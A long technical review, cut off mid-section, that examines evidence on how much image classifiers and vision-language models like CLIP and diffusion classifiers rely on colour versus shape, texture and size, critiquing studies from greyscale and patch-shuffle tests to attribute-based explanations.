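People lost almost no accuracy when the images were in greyscale. The ResNet50 with basic training lost about 8 per cent of its accuracy in greyscale, and 72 per cent when the 6 × 6 shuffle broke up local shape. Of the four alterations, greyscale reduced accuracy the least for every network except ConvMixer. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to people overall.

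The two versions of ResNet50 have the same design, so the difference between them comes from training. The modern version was trained for longer, on images altered in more ways. It did a little better in greyscale and much better with shuffled patches. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that some of the training alterations resemble those in the test, so the network may have done better simply because it had seen similar changes before. Comparisons between designs are even harder to interpret. For instance, EfficientNet did much better than MobileNetV3 in greyscale, but it had also trained on an additional 300 million images and received larger pictures.

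### How much the test can show

The photographs were easier than average because, for most categories, the researchers picked the ones that a ResNet50 classified most confidently. If colour adds 2 points to the score of the right class, switching to greyscale changes the label of an image on which that class leads by 1 point, but not of one on which it leads by 6. Selecting confident images leaves out many of the close cases, so the losses across all photographs are probably larger.

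The broad categories also make the test easier, since a network that mistakes one breed of dog for another in greyscale still gets "dog" right. But a network can miss the 0.5 threshold even when it gives the right category the highest probability, which makes the test stricter. When the researchers accepted the most probable category instead, the greyscale figure for the basic ResNet50 rose from 0.924 to 0.944.

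Converting a photograph to greyscale keeps lightness, so a panda's black and white patches remain, as does the contrast between a pale lemon and dark leaves. A greyscale test therefore measures only a classifier's reliance on hue and saturation.

The comparison between colour and shape also depends on how strongly the researchers disrupted the shape. The basic ResNet50 kept 92.1% of its accuracy with a 2 × 2 grid, almost exactly what it kept in greyscale, but only 54.8% with a 4 × 4 grid and 6.9% with an 8 × 8 grid. Greyscale has no equivalent levels of strength, so no particular grid makes the comparison fair. Severe disruption of shape reduces accuracy far more than complete removal of hue, but the ratio between the two losses depends on which grid is used.

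Shuffling also adds straight lines where the patches meet. In a control test, Burgert and colleagues drew these lines on otherwise intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet50's score to 0.540. The full shuffle reduced it much further, so the loss of shape accounts for most of the drop, but not all of it.

Human accuracy alone also cannot reveal a small benefit from colour, because people named nearly every original photograph correctly. Singh and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people named objects fastest when the objects had their usual colours, more slowly in greyscale and slowest in the wrong colours. The benefit was clearest for natural objects, such as fruit.

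The 16-category test included no wrong colours, so it did not measure the effect of misleading colour. Burgert and colleagues tested wrong colours in a separate experiment, using channel shuffle on different kinds of image, and the results mostly resembled those for greyscale. But they did not record which class the wrong colours suggested.

### Class by class

Because an average over many classes could hide some that depend on colour, Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy depended more on local shape than on colour in 94.2 per cent of the classes, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6 per cent. So in more than a fifth of the classes, removing colour reduced accuracy at least as much as smoothing the texture.

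This version of the test was harder because the network had to pick one of 1,000 narrow classes. Relative accuracy after smoothing averaged 0.62, compared with 0.795 for the basic ResNet50 on the 16 categories. This supports the suspicion that testing with broad categories misses some of the losses.

The classes that depended unusually strongly on colour included sunglasses, swimsuits, ladles, coffeepots, chains and gongs. None of these has one typical colour, and the researchers do not explain the list. The networks may have been using the colour of the surroundings, such as the skin around sunglasses and swimsuits. The list could also be partly noise, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so each image changes its class's accuracy by two percentage points.

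### Medical and satellite images

What a network relies on also depends on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite and aerial images. Guessing is easier when there are few classes, so they adjusted relative accuracy for chance:

$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}.$$

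For example, suppose a ten-class network's accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. Its relative accuracy is 0.56. Guessing would achieve 10 per cent, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 0.50.

On everyday photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most, and converting the images to greyscale reduced it only a little. Greyscale caused a substantial loss on most of the medical collections, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue because colour is part of the diagnosis. It made no difference to chest X-rays, which are already grey. The networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the others did, but they also lost noticeable accuracy without colour, probably because water, crops and bare soil tend to have different colours.

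The main comparison is slightly uneven, because the photograph networks had already trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from scratch. When the photograph networks also started from scratch, they became more sensitive to the loss of colour and texture. When the satellite networks started from ImageNet, removing texture or colour did up to 20 per cent less damage. The broad differences between the kinds of image remained. Singh and colleagues had found the same benefit from earlier training, so part of the apparent effect of using photographs comes from having trained on a large and varied collection.

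### Does colour account for 58 per cent of bird recognition?

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger figure for colour in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They attributed 58 per cent of the recognition of bird species to colour, and 21 per cent each to shape and texture. For a collection of vehicles, the shares were 33 per cent for colour, 35 for shape and 32 for texture.

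These shares come from a purpose-built system that cuts the object out of its background and makes three images from it. The shape image shows the object's outline and estimated depth, and the texture image consists of four grey patches from its surface. For the colour image, the system breaks the picture into waves of different widths and shifts them at random, which destroys the layout but keeps the overall colours. A separate ResNet-18 learns to classify each kind of image, and a small final network combines the three networks' activations.

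To obtain the shares, Ge and colleagues calculate how sensitive the probability of a class is to each activation from one network, such as the colour network. They multiply each activation by its sensitivity, add up the products and replace a negative total with zero. They then average these totals over many images to get colour's contribution, which they express as a percentage of the three networks' combined contributions.

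The 58 per cent figure describes how this system solves the task. An ordinary classifier has no separate colour network, and nothing forces it to learn colour as thoroughly. Ge and colleagues attribute the figure to the birds' similar shapes and feathery textures, which often make colour the best way to tell them apart. The figure also does not mean that converting the photographs to greyscale would remove 58 per cent of the accuracy.

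A removal test on the same kind of system ranked colour and texture differently from their shares. On a set of 12 classes that differ mainly in shape, colour's share was 19 per cent and texture's was 34. But in an appendix, Ge and colleagues report that removing the colour network reduced accuracy from 95 per cent to 89, while removing the texture network reduced it only to 92.

The colour images may also contain some texture, because the random shifts preserve the strength of each wave, and with it some information about how coarse or fine the pattern is. On the same 12 classes, the colour network reached 71 per cent accuracy, whereas people shown the colour images reached only 16.8 per cent. This gap shows that the scrambled images contain a lot of information that people cannot easily use, but it does not prove that the images retain texture, because the network had trained on such images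 and the people had not.

Among the nine species listed in the appendix, colour's share ranges from 20.4 per cent for the American pipit, a streaky brown bird, to 99.2 per cent for the bright yellow Kentucky warbler. Tests by Singh and colleagues on the same collection give some independent support for the importance of colour, because ordinary networks lost a great deal of accuracy on greyscale images of birds. Colour probably does matter to ordinary bird classifiers, but the 58 per cent figure does not measure how much.

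### Unusual colours and sizes in photographs

Burgert and colleagues did not test size. Two extensions of ImageNet provide some evidence about it, and one of them also covers colour.

In *ImageNet-X* (Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked which of 16 factors differed, including colour, shape, texture and an unusually small or large object. The researchers then picked out the main difference for each image, which was colour in 6,138 images, a smaller object in 1,449, shape in 675, texture in 283 and a larger object in 151.

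The ratio for each factor is a model's error rate on the images that differed in that way, divided by its error rate on all images. A ratio of 1 means the difference is not associated with extra mistakes. One vision transformer with 84 per cent accuracy had ratios slightly above 2 for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes, so it was wrong on about a third of those images. Across more than 200 models, texture and shape were among the factors with low accuracy, while colour and larger objects were among those with high accuracy.

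An object in an unusual colour is therefore not especially hard for these models to recognise, at least when the colour occurs naturally. But Idrissi and colleagues also found that the training images vary in much the same ways as the validation images. A network that recognises a green car was probably trained on images of green cars, and might still fail on a colour missing from its training images. The ratios are also only associations, since an object with an unusual texture may be hard to recognise for other reasons.

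*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) changed the size of objects directly. It cut animals out of photographs, filled in the background, and put each animal back at a different size, using an image generator to blend the edges. ResNet50 had an accuracy of 92.69 per cent on the original photographs. Its accuracy fell by 7.25 percentage points when the animal covered 10 per cent of the picture, 10.51 points at 8 per cent and 21.26 points at 5 per cent. Making the animal as large as would fit lowered accuracy by only 2.71 points. Running a photograph through the generator without asking for any particular change lowered it by 1.97 points, so enlargement itself had little effect.

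Small animals are clearly harder to recognise, but this does not show that the network uses size to predict the label. In a picture 224 pixels on a side, an animal covering 5 per cent has only about 2,500 pixels, so shrinking it also removes details of its shape and texture. If the network had learned that animals of a certain class cover a certain area, enlarging them should also make them harder to recognise. Li and colleagues did not alter the animals' colours, so we cannot tell from their results whether size or colour matters more.

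### Are conflict tests reliable?

The conclusion that networks prefer texture came from a conflict test, and researchers have since questioned such tests. Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills more of the picture. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking icons that showed outlines of the categories, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

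*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the images are hard to recognise. In one, an elephant's texture almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 classes, they named the shape in only 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. People also often disagreed about the textures.

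The shape-bias score hides such failures because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has a shape bias of 0.8, and so does one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. Restricting the possible answers can also mislead. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that does not offer "rabbit" records "cat" as its answer.

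Kim and colleagues built a replacement test that uses separate images for shape and texture and measures how high the correct class ranks among all the classes. ResNet50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. Burgert and colleagues also concluded from their suppression test that the network is not strongly biased towards texture, although Kim and colleagues criticise that test for not fully accounting for fine texture.

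Results from suppression tests can conflict just as sharply. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, removed shape by dividing each picture into 32 irregular cells and filling them with random pieces of the same picture. They removed texture by smoothing the picture thousands of times while preserving its edges. ResNet101, a deeper version of ResNet50, had an accuracy of 0.848 without shape and 0.326 without texture. The basic ResNet50 tested by Burgert and colleagues was instead more accurate without texture than without shape.

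The number of pieces is nearly the same, since a 6 × 6 grid has 36, but the networks, their training, the strength of the smoothing and the shape of the pieces all differed. The shape of the pieces alone can greatly affect accuracy. Across 43 models, Heinert and colleagues found an average accuracy of 0.854 with irregular cells, 0.688 with an 8 × 8 grid of squares and 0.343 with diamonds about the size of those squares. Their shuffled pictures kept the original colours, so the networks may have used colour as well as texture to recognise them.

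Whether networks rely more on shape or on texture therefore remains unsettled, and the answer depends on how the experimenter degrades the images. The claim that colour matters less than shape depends partly on this dispute, but the small loss of accuracy in greyscale does not, because that test involves neither shuffling nor smoothing.

Most of these criticisms also do not apply to the diagonal test by Scimeca and colleagues, in which networks followed colour over shape and size. The test's objects are plain and easy to recognise, the possible answers are exactly the classes the network learned, and it reports a separate accuracy for each cue instead of a ratio.

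### Why colour can win among equals and still matter little

Colour is rarely as good a guide to the label in photographs as it was in the diagonal test. Suppose colour alone could narrow ImageNet's 1,000 classes down to 100 equally likely ones, which is probably generous. Picking the right one would still take $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, extra bits per image. The description-length theory of Marty and colleagues counts the bits needed to correct a rule's errors as part of its description length. Over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, these corrections add up to about 8.5 million bits. Even a very long shape rule would be worth learning if it removed most of them. A shape rule saves no bits on the diagonal set, because colour leaves no errors to correct there.

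The results on greyscale photographs fit this explanation. A network that had learned only colour, as some networks did on dSprites, could only guess once the colour was removed. The photograph networks kept most of their accuracy, so they must have learned other cues. When Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed both shape and texture, leaving only colour, accuracy almost disappeared.

A network can recognise photographs without depending much on colour and still favour colour when it is retrained on a new task. For example, the ImageNet network that Eulig and colleagues retrained on digits relied on hue when position would have worked as well.

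The same thing can happen within a single large collection, as with school buses that are always yellow. A greyscale test may not reveal the problem, because the network could recognise a grey bus by its shape and still reject a red one. Even if the network failed on every grey school bus, its overall accuracy across a thousand classes would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

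## Do models trained on images and text follow colour or the object?

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, models trained on images and text learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels, so they can associate an object's name with the words for its usual colour. CLIP, the best-known of these models, loses little accuracy on greyscale photographs, but in a 2026 test it recognised only about half of a set of pictures of fruit and vegetables in varied and often unusual colours. When a picture contains two objects, CLIP also tends to give one object the colour of the other.

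### How CLIP uses class names

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, after training it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. It consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, $F_I$, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length, $F_T$. The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\lVert F_I\rVert\,\lVert F_T\rVert}.$$

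Contrastive training raises the score of each picture with its own caption and lowers its score with the captions of other pictures.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon" and "a photo of an aubergine". CLIP scores how well each phrase matches the image, and the phrase with the highest score gives the label. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. Multiplying the scores by 100 and applying softmax converts them to probabilities, so a small difference in score can produce a large difference in probability. If "aubergine" scores 0.25 and "lemon" scores 0.23, the probability of "aubergine" is 88 per cent.

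### The fruit test

In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP on fruit and vegetables in many colours. They started from a public collection with 37 classes and ten test images per class. They asked ChatGPT to group the class names by colour, then paired every name with each of the nine resulting colours. This gave 333 search phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". They downloaded 20 web images for each phrase and removed irrelevant ones by hand. The resulting set of 6,050 images was labelled with the original 37 classes, regardless of colour.

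A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder labelled 81.02 per cent of the standard test images correctly, but only 51.25 per cent of the colour variants. Guessing would score less than 3 per cent, so CLIP still recognised many of the variants. Some of its wrong labels named objects that usually have the colour shown. For example, when the image showed a yellow aubergine, its prediction shifted towards "lemon".

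Gare and colleagues also tried attribute prompts, which add descriptive words to the class names, choosing the words that CLIP matches best with example images of each class. These prompts raised accuracy to 85.63 per cent on the standard images and 55.09 per cent on the colour variants. The gain was slightly larger on the standard images, so the gap grew from 29.8 to 30.5 points. The prompts made CLIP better at recognising fruit in general, but not more robust to unusual colours. In early experiments, editing the words by hand, such as replacing "yellow" with "purple" for an oddly coloured lemon, brought only small gains.

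### What else differs between the two sets?

Gare and colleagues attribute the 30-point fall to colour alone, but the two sets of images also differ in other ways. The colour variants include sketches and drawings as well as naturally rare varieties and artificially coloured fruit. This version of CLIP does poorly on line drawings whatever their colour, scoring 55.31 per cent on ImageNet photographs but only 31.58 per cent on colourless sketches of the same classes.

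If a quarter of the colour variants were drawings, and CLIP lost the same share of its accuracy on them as it did on the ImageNet sketches, the drawings alone would reduce its score from 81 to about 72 per cent. Colour and any other differences would account for the remaining drop of roughly 21 points. The source of the images may matter too. On ImageNetV2, a newer collection of photographs of the ImageNet classes, the same model scored 49.39 per cent, almost six points below its score on the original collection.

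The test probably also understates the effect of colour, because the researchers paired each name with all nine colours, so roughly one search in nine was for the fruit in its usual colour. If CLIP recognised 81 per cent of those images, its accuracy on the rest was only about 47.5 per cent.

The study does not report how often people recognise the variants, and even a person might take a green lemon for a lime. The yellow aubergine shows that CLIP can follow colour, but the study does not count how many wrong answers named a class of the same colour as the picture, so we cannot tell how many mistakes came from following colour.

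### Grey pictures and wrongly coloured ones

In the 16-category test by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP kept 98 per cent of its accuracy when the images were turned to greyscale. On the fruit variants, its accuracy was only 63 per cent of what it was on the standard images. A model that uses both colour and shape could produce this pattern. The mixed classifier with weights 2 and 1, for example, kept its label for a grey circle but not for a blue one. CLIP's small loss in greyscale therefore does not show that it will ignore a misleading colour.

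However, the two results are not a controlled comparison. The greyscale test asked CLIP to tell dogs from knives and aeroplanes, which differ greatly in shape. Many fruits are round and about the same size, so CLIP might lose much more than 2 per cent of its accuracy on grey fruit. The two studies may also have used different versions of CLIP. A yellow aubergine lacks the expected purple and also has a misleading colour, so the fall in accuracy combines both effects.

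Converting the 6,050 colour variants to greyscale would help separate these effects. It would remove misleading colours, such as yellow on an aubergine, but keep the images as drawings. If accuracy rose, misleading colour must have caused some of the original mistakes. Gare and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

An earlier study, *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022), gives a possible reason for CLIP's sensitivity to colour. The researchers showed CLIP a lemon beside an aubergine and tested which colour it gave the lemon by scoring the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is …" with each of five colour words at the end. CLIP chose purple for the lemon, and yellow when asked about the aubergine.

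A repeat of the test used 494 pictures, each showing two different fruits or vegetables in their natural colours. CLIP named the right colour 1.1 per cent of the time, far below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and the other object's colour 93.2 per cent of the time. With one object per picture, it was right in 92.9 per cent of cases, so it could recognise the colours. Changing the positions or relative sizes of the two objects made almost no difference.

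Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. They argue that CLIP treats a picture as a "bag of concepts", with no record of which colour belongs to which object. The picture of the lemon and aubergine contains the concepts lemon, yellow, aubergine and purple. Because lemons are usually yellow, the word "lemon" already covers the first two. Adding "purple" to the caption covers a third concept and adding "yellow" does not, so "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon".

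The fruit test is different, because each label names a kind of fruit and the misleading colour belongs to that fruit itself. The same association could still explain the mistakes. In a picture of a yellow aubergine, "lemon" matches the colour, while "aubergine" matches the shape but also implies purple, which the picture does not contain.

If the bias comes from learned associations, it should disappear when the colours are unfamiliar. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of fruit in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon beside a green aubergine. CLIP chose the colour of the object in question 43.6 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 51.7 per cent. It no longer strongly favoured the other object's colour, but it still did not match each colour to its object.

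### Does other training remove the bias?

Yamada and colleagues found much less bias in some models that generate text. OFA, which learned only by predicting text one piece at a time, named the right colour 85.5 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 7.8 per cent. Models that combined this kind of training with contrastive training showed an intermediate amount of bias. The training method may therefore matter, although OFA also differs from CLIP in design.

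Yamada and colleagues then added a network to CLIP that processes the image and text together, and trained it to answer questions about pictures. On natural colours, it named the right colour 35.2 per cent of the time and the other object's colour 9.4 per cent of the time, so it often named a colour that neither object had. On unnatural colours, its accuracy was 21.6 per cent, about half that of the original CLIP. They conclude that the extra training mostly taught the model which colours objects usually have. One of the other variants, trained on a much larger collection of images and text, reached 57.4 per cent on unnatural colours.

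*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP loses information about which attribute belongs to which object when it compares an image with a text, but not within the image or the text alone. The image encoder may therefore record that a lemon is the yellow object in a picture, even though the matching score does not use this information.

### Classifying with an image generator

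A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove random noise from pictures, guided by a caption. It can also serve as a classifier. One adds noise to a picture, asks the model to predict that noise under each possible caption, and chooses the caption that gives the smallest error. For a caption $c$, the error is

$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\Theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right].$$

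Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the compressed picture with noise added at level $t$, $\epsilon_\Theta$ is the model's prediction of the noise, and $w_t$ is the weight given to level $t$. The model should predict the noise more accurately when the caption describes the picture correctly.

In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a diffusion classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open model of the same kind as CLIP. Both use the same text encoder, so the comparison is mainly about how they match the text with the picture. They repeated the two-object test with natural and unnatural colours and added other attributes, such as shape. For instance, the picture might show a square table and a round clock, and the model had to choose whether the table was square or round. The results table gives the percentage of answers that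 named the right attribute and the percentage that named the other object's.

| Attribute | OpenCLIP: right | OpenCLIP: other object's | Diffusion: right | Diffusion: other object's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 11.2 | 86.7 | 21.2 | 64.0 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.9 | 36.1 | 61.5 | 33.9 |
| Shape | 38.2 | 61.9 | 55.4 | 44.6 |
| Size | 33.8 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

With natural colours, the diffusion classifier confused the objects less often than OpenCLIP, but still usually gave the colour of the wrong object. With unnatural colours, both models were right more than half the time. OpenCLIP therefore did better than the original CLIP did in the earlier test, though the two tests used different pictures.

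For shape and size, the percentages for the two possible answers add up to about 100, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The diffusion classifier scored only slightly above that, and OpenCLIP well below it. The diffusion classifier was less biased, as Fathi and colleagues say, but these results do not show that it can reliably tell which object is square or big. For material, it was right 7.9 per cent of the time and OpenCLIP 25.9 per cent, which contradicts their statement that the diffusion classifier attached attributes correctly more often in every category.

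Both models confused natural colours more often than shapes or sizes. One likely reason is that carrots are almost always orange, whereas tables and trucks vary more in shape and size. The natural-colour set also consisted of real photographs, while the shape and size sets were generated.

Fathi and colleagues also looked at which parts of a picture the diffusion model linked with the word "carrot". In a picture of a carrot and an aubergine, the model linked the word to the aubergine when the caption was "a purple carrot" and to the carrot when it was "an orange carrot". The link also followed the colour word in pictures with unnatural colours. These are individual examples, but they suggest that a colour word can make the model link an object's name to a different object.

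### Large objects and their backgrounds

Size can affect these models through the area an object covers, as well as through the words "big" and "small". A diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole picture, so an object that covers more of the picture has more influence on the result. If a fork covers 40 per cent of the picture, an average error of 0.01 over the fork counts as much as an average error of 0.08 over a cup that covers 5 per cent.

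Fathi and colleagues tested the effect of object size with scenes of two to five objects, one clearly larger than the others. Each model had to choose between a correct caption and one that named a wrong object. When the wrong name replaced the largest object, the diffusion classifier chose correctly 95.3 per cent of the time. When it replaced a smaller object, accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent, not far above chance. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.7 to 76.8 per cent. Word order also changed between the two conditions, but a further analysis of the diffusion model's errors suggested that size mattered more. The results show that large objects can dominate the decision, but not that the model uses an object's size to identify it.

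Background colour also affected accuracy. In another test with 20 classes, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent on the original images to 76.8 per cent with conflicting background colours and 81.3 per cent with no background. OpenCLIP scored 97.5 per cent on the originals, 92.0 per cent with conflicting background colours and 97.1 per cent with no background. Conflicting colours therefore reduced both models' accuracy more than removing the background did. This comparison is better controlled than the one between grey photographs and unusual fruit, because the objects and models were the same, but removing the background takes away more than colour.

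### Which words can CLIP find in a picture?

Models trained on images and text also seem to match words to pictures better for colour than for size. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used heat maps to see which parts of a picture contribute to its match with a word. For 50 computer-generated scenes of simple objects, they compared the heat map for a word such as "red" or "small" with the true outlines of the objects the word described. They measured the agreement by cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match.

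| Kind of word | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Colour | 0.665 |
| Shape | 0.596 |
| Material | 0.577 |
| Size | 0.465 |
| Location | 0.276 |

Colour came first on four of the five measures, and shape was very slightly ahead on the other. In one example, the heat map for "small cube" was almost the same as the one for "cube", so the word "small" had little effect. This makes sense, because a single patch of the picture can show that something is red, but judging whether it is small requires comparing it with other objects.

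Zhao and colleagues also found that the heat map for a phrase closely resembles the sum of the maps for its words. The average similarity was 0.975 when the adjective and noun both fitted the picture. This is consistent with CLIP treating a phrase as a collection of separate concepts, and may help explain how "purple lemon" can match a picture of two different fruits.

The evidence has limits. Similarity depends partly on how much of the picture the objects cover. A uniform heat map would score 0.2 for an object covering 4 per cent of the picture, and 0.5 for one covering 25 per cent. The correlations between the maps and the outlines were only 0.04 for colour and 0.01 for size. Even a perfect map for "red" would show only that CLIP can find red things, not how much it relies on redness to recognise a strawberry.

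CLIP also handles black, white and grey differently from other colours. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell, 2025) tested how well it names the colour of simple shapes on plain backgrounds. When neither the shape nor the background was black, white or grey, CLIP named the shape's colour correctly 83 per cent of the time. When a black, white or grey shape stood on a coloured background, it almost always named the background's colour instead. This might help explain why CLIP loses little accuracy on greyscale photographs, since grey may not suggest another class the way yellow suggests a lemon. That is only a guess, because the test involved naming colours, not objects.

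### Models that answer questions about pictures

Newer multimodal models combine an image encoder with a large language model and give written answers to questions about pictures. Some recent research on colour in these models has little to do with objects. For instance, in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) changed the colour of written words and measured how the models judged the tone of the text.

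Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more relevant test in *ColorBench*. They made nine recoloured copies of each of 493 pictures by shifting the hues of the whole picture, the object being asked about or a large unrelated area. They asked 32 models the same question about all ten versions of each picture, choosing questions whose answers did not depend on colour. A model passed on a picture only if it answered correctly every time. Models passed on between 38.7 and 86.2 per cent of the pictures. GPT-4o passed on 46.2 per cent, or 69.9 per cent when asked to reason step by step.

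This is a strict measure. A model that answered 97 per cent of the questions correctly, with errors scattered at random, would pass on only 74 per cent of the pictures. A model also fails if it gets the original picture wrong. The scores show that many models answered inconsistently, but not how much the colour changes reduced accuracy.

Another part of the same benchmark compares misleading colour with missing colour more directly. It tests models on pictures of camouflaged objects, whose colours match their surroundings. Most of the models did better when Liang and colleagues converted these pictures to greyscale, evidently because the colour had been misleading them. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not apply to the latest ones.

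*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that multimodal models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested models on generated pictures that contradict common sense, such as a black banana or a cat larger than a house. The best model answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 96 per cent for people. This overall score does not show how often an unusual colour leads a model to name the wrong object, because the pictures also feature strange sizes, places and physical events, and the questions also cover counting and position.

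## How can an explanation in named attributes measure reliance on colour?

To produce an attribute-based explanation, researchers link words such as "white", "striped" or "small" to numbers inside a network and measure how strongly the class score depends on each number. If a higher number for "white" raises the score for "polar bear", this shows that the classifier relies on colour only if the number also rises when the animal in the picture is whiter. In several experiments, the numbers did not correspond this well to the attributes they were named after.

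Consider a model that computes its class scores entirely from attribute values. Let $t$ be the whiteness of the animal in the picture, $a_k$ the model's value for attribute $k$, and $z$ the score of a class. For a small change in whiteness, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_k}\,\frac{da_k}{dt}.$$

The left side is the model's reliance on whiteness. An attribute-based explanation supplies $\partial z/\partial a_k$, the effect of each attribute value on the score, but usually not $da_k/dt$, the effect of the animal's colour on each attribute value. If whiter fur left the "white" value unchanged, that value could decide the class without the animal's colour affecting the decision. Whiter fur might also raise the "arctic" value, and colour would then influence the decision through an attribute that doesn't name a colour.

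### Concept vectors and concept bottlenecks

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which are named directions in the activations of an existing network. To study "red", a researcher trains a linear probe to separate pictures of red things from random pictures by their activations in one layer. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the probe's boundary points towards "red". For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the product $\nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$ is positive if a small step in that direction would raise $h_k$, the score of class $k$. The result for a class is the fraction of its images with a positive product. Because any set of pictures yields some vector, the researcher repeats the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and keeps only results that differ reliably from 0.5. By this measure,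 red was important for fire engines in two widely used networks. The fraction does not measure the size of the effect, so a tiny positive effect in every image gives 1.0, while a large one in 60 per cent of images gives 0.6.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built the attributes into the network instead. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of attributes and then predicts the class from that list alone. To classify 200 bird species, they used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes. Their best version identified the species correctly in 80.1 per cent of pictures, compared with 82.5 per cent for an ordinary network. A user can change the model's value for "black wing" and see whether the predicted species changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this changes a value in the model, not the bird. The test therefore measures $\partial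 z/\partial a_k$ but not $da_k/dt$.

### From image features to attributes to a class

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2024) developed a related method in *Multilevel explainable artificial intelligence*, and Aysel (2025) gives the details in a doctoral thesis, *Multilevel Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their main test used Animals with Attributes 2, which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The dataset also includes experts' scores, from 0 to 100, for each kind of animal on 85 attributes. Dalmatians score 100 for "spots", and grizzly bears score 78 for "strong". The attributes include eight colours, "big" and "small", and abstract ones such as "domestic".

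The model has three parts. A pretrained ResNet101 turns a photograph into an 8 × 8 grid of features, with 2,048 numbers at each position. A new layer converts these features into 85 maps, one per attribute, and averages each map into a single value. A small network then turns the 85 values into a score for each of the 50 animals.

The small network learns first, from the experts' table alone. It trains on 100 copies of each animal's row, each with a few values changed at random, and its weights then stay fixed. The attribute layer learns next, from photographs labelled only with the animal's name, not with attributes such as "brown". It has to find attribute values from which the small network can predict the right animal.

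To explain a decision, Aysel calculates the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each attribute,

$$u_k = \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_k},$$

and lists the attributes with the largest gradients. The map for each attribute also serves as a heat map of where in the photograph its value came from.

For the simple classifier $d = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$, the gradient with respect to colour is $w_c$, so it measures the reliance exactly. In a nonlinear network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of small changes. The gradient also does not show whether the attribute is present. In a linear model, the gradient for "white" is the same for a white animal as for a black one. Ge and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying each gradient by the activation.

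### A grizzly bear classified as a polar bear

In one of Aysel's examples, the model gave a photograph of a grizzly bear an 82 per cent probability of being a polar bear and 16 per cent of being a grizzly. White had the largest gradient for "polar bear", followed by pads, coastal, fish and patches. Brown had the largest for "grizzly bear", followed by forest, muscle, cave and bipedal. Aysel then placed a brown patch over the area that the "white" map had highlighted. The model now classified the animal as a grizzly with 91 per cent probability, and the "brown" map highlighted the bear's head and the patch.

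This is better evidence than the gradients alone, because it comes from changing the picture itself. The effect was also large. Before the change, "grizzly bear" was about a fifth as probable as "polar bear". Afterwards, "grizzly bear" had a probability of 91 per cent, which made it at least ten times as probable as "polar bear".

But the patch removed white, added brown and hid the texture and outline underneath, all at once. A grey patch in the same place would have shown how much of the change came from losing the white area, and a brown patch somewhere else would have shown whether the position mattered. Aysel reports neither control, and a single photograph cannot show how often such a patch would correct a mistake. The example does show that the explanation could be used to find a change to the picture that corrected the mistake.

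### Measuring an attribute in bits

Aysel also measures how much each attribute reveals about the class, using mutual information. The uncertainty about the class $Y$ of a randomly chosen picture is its entropy,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

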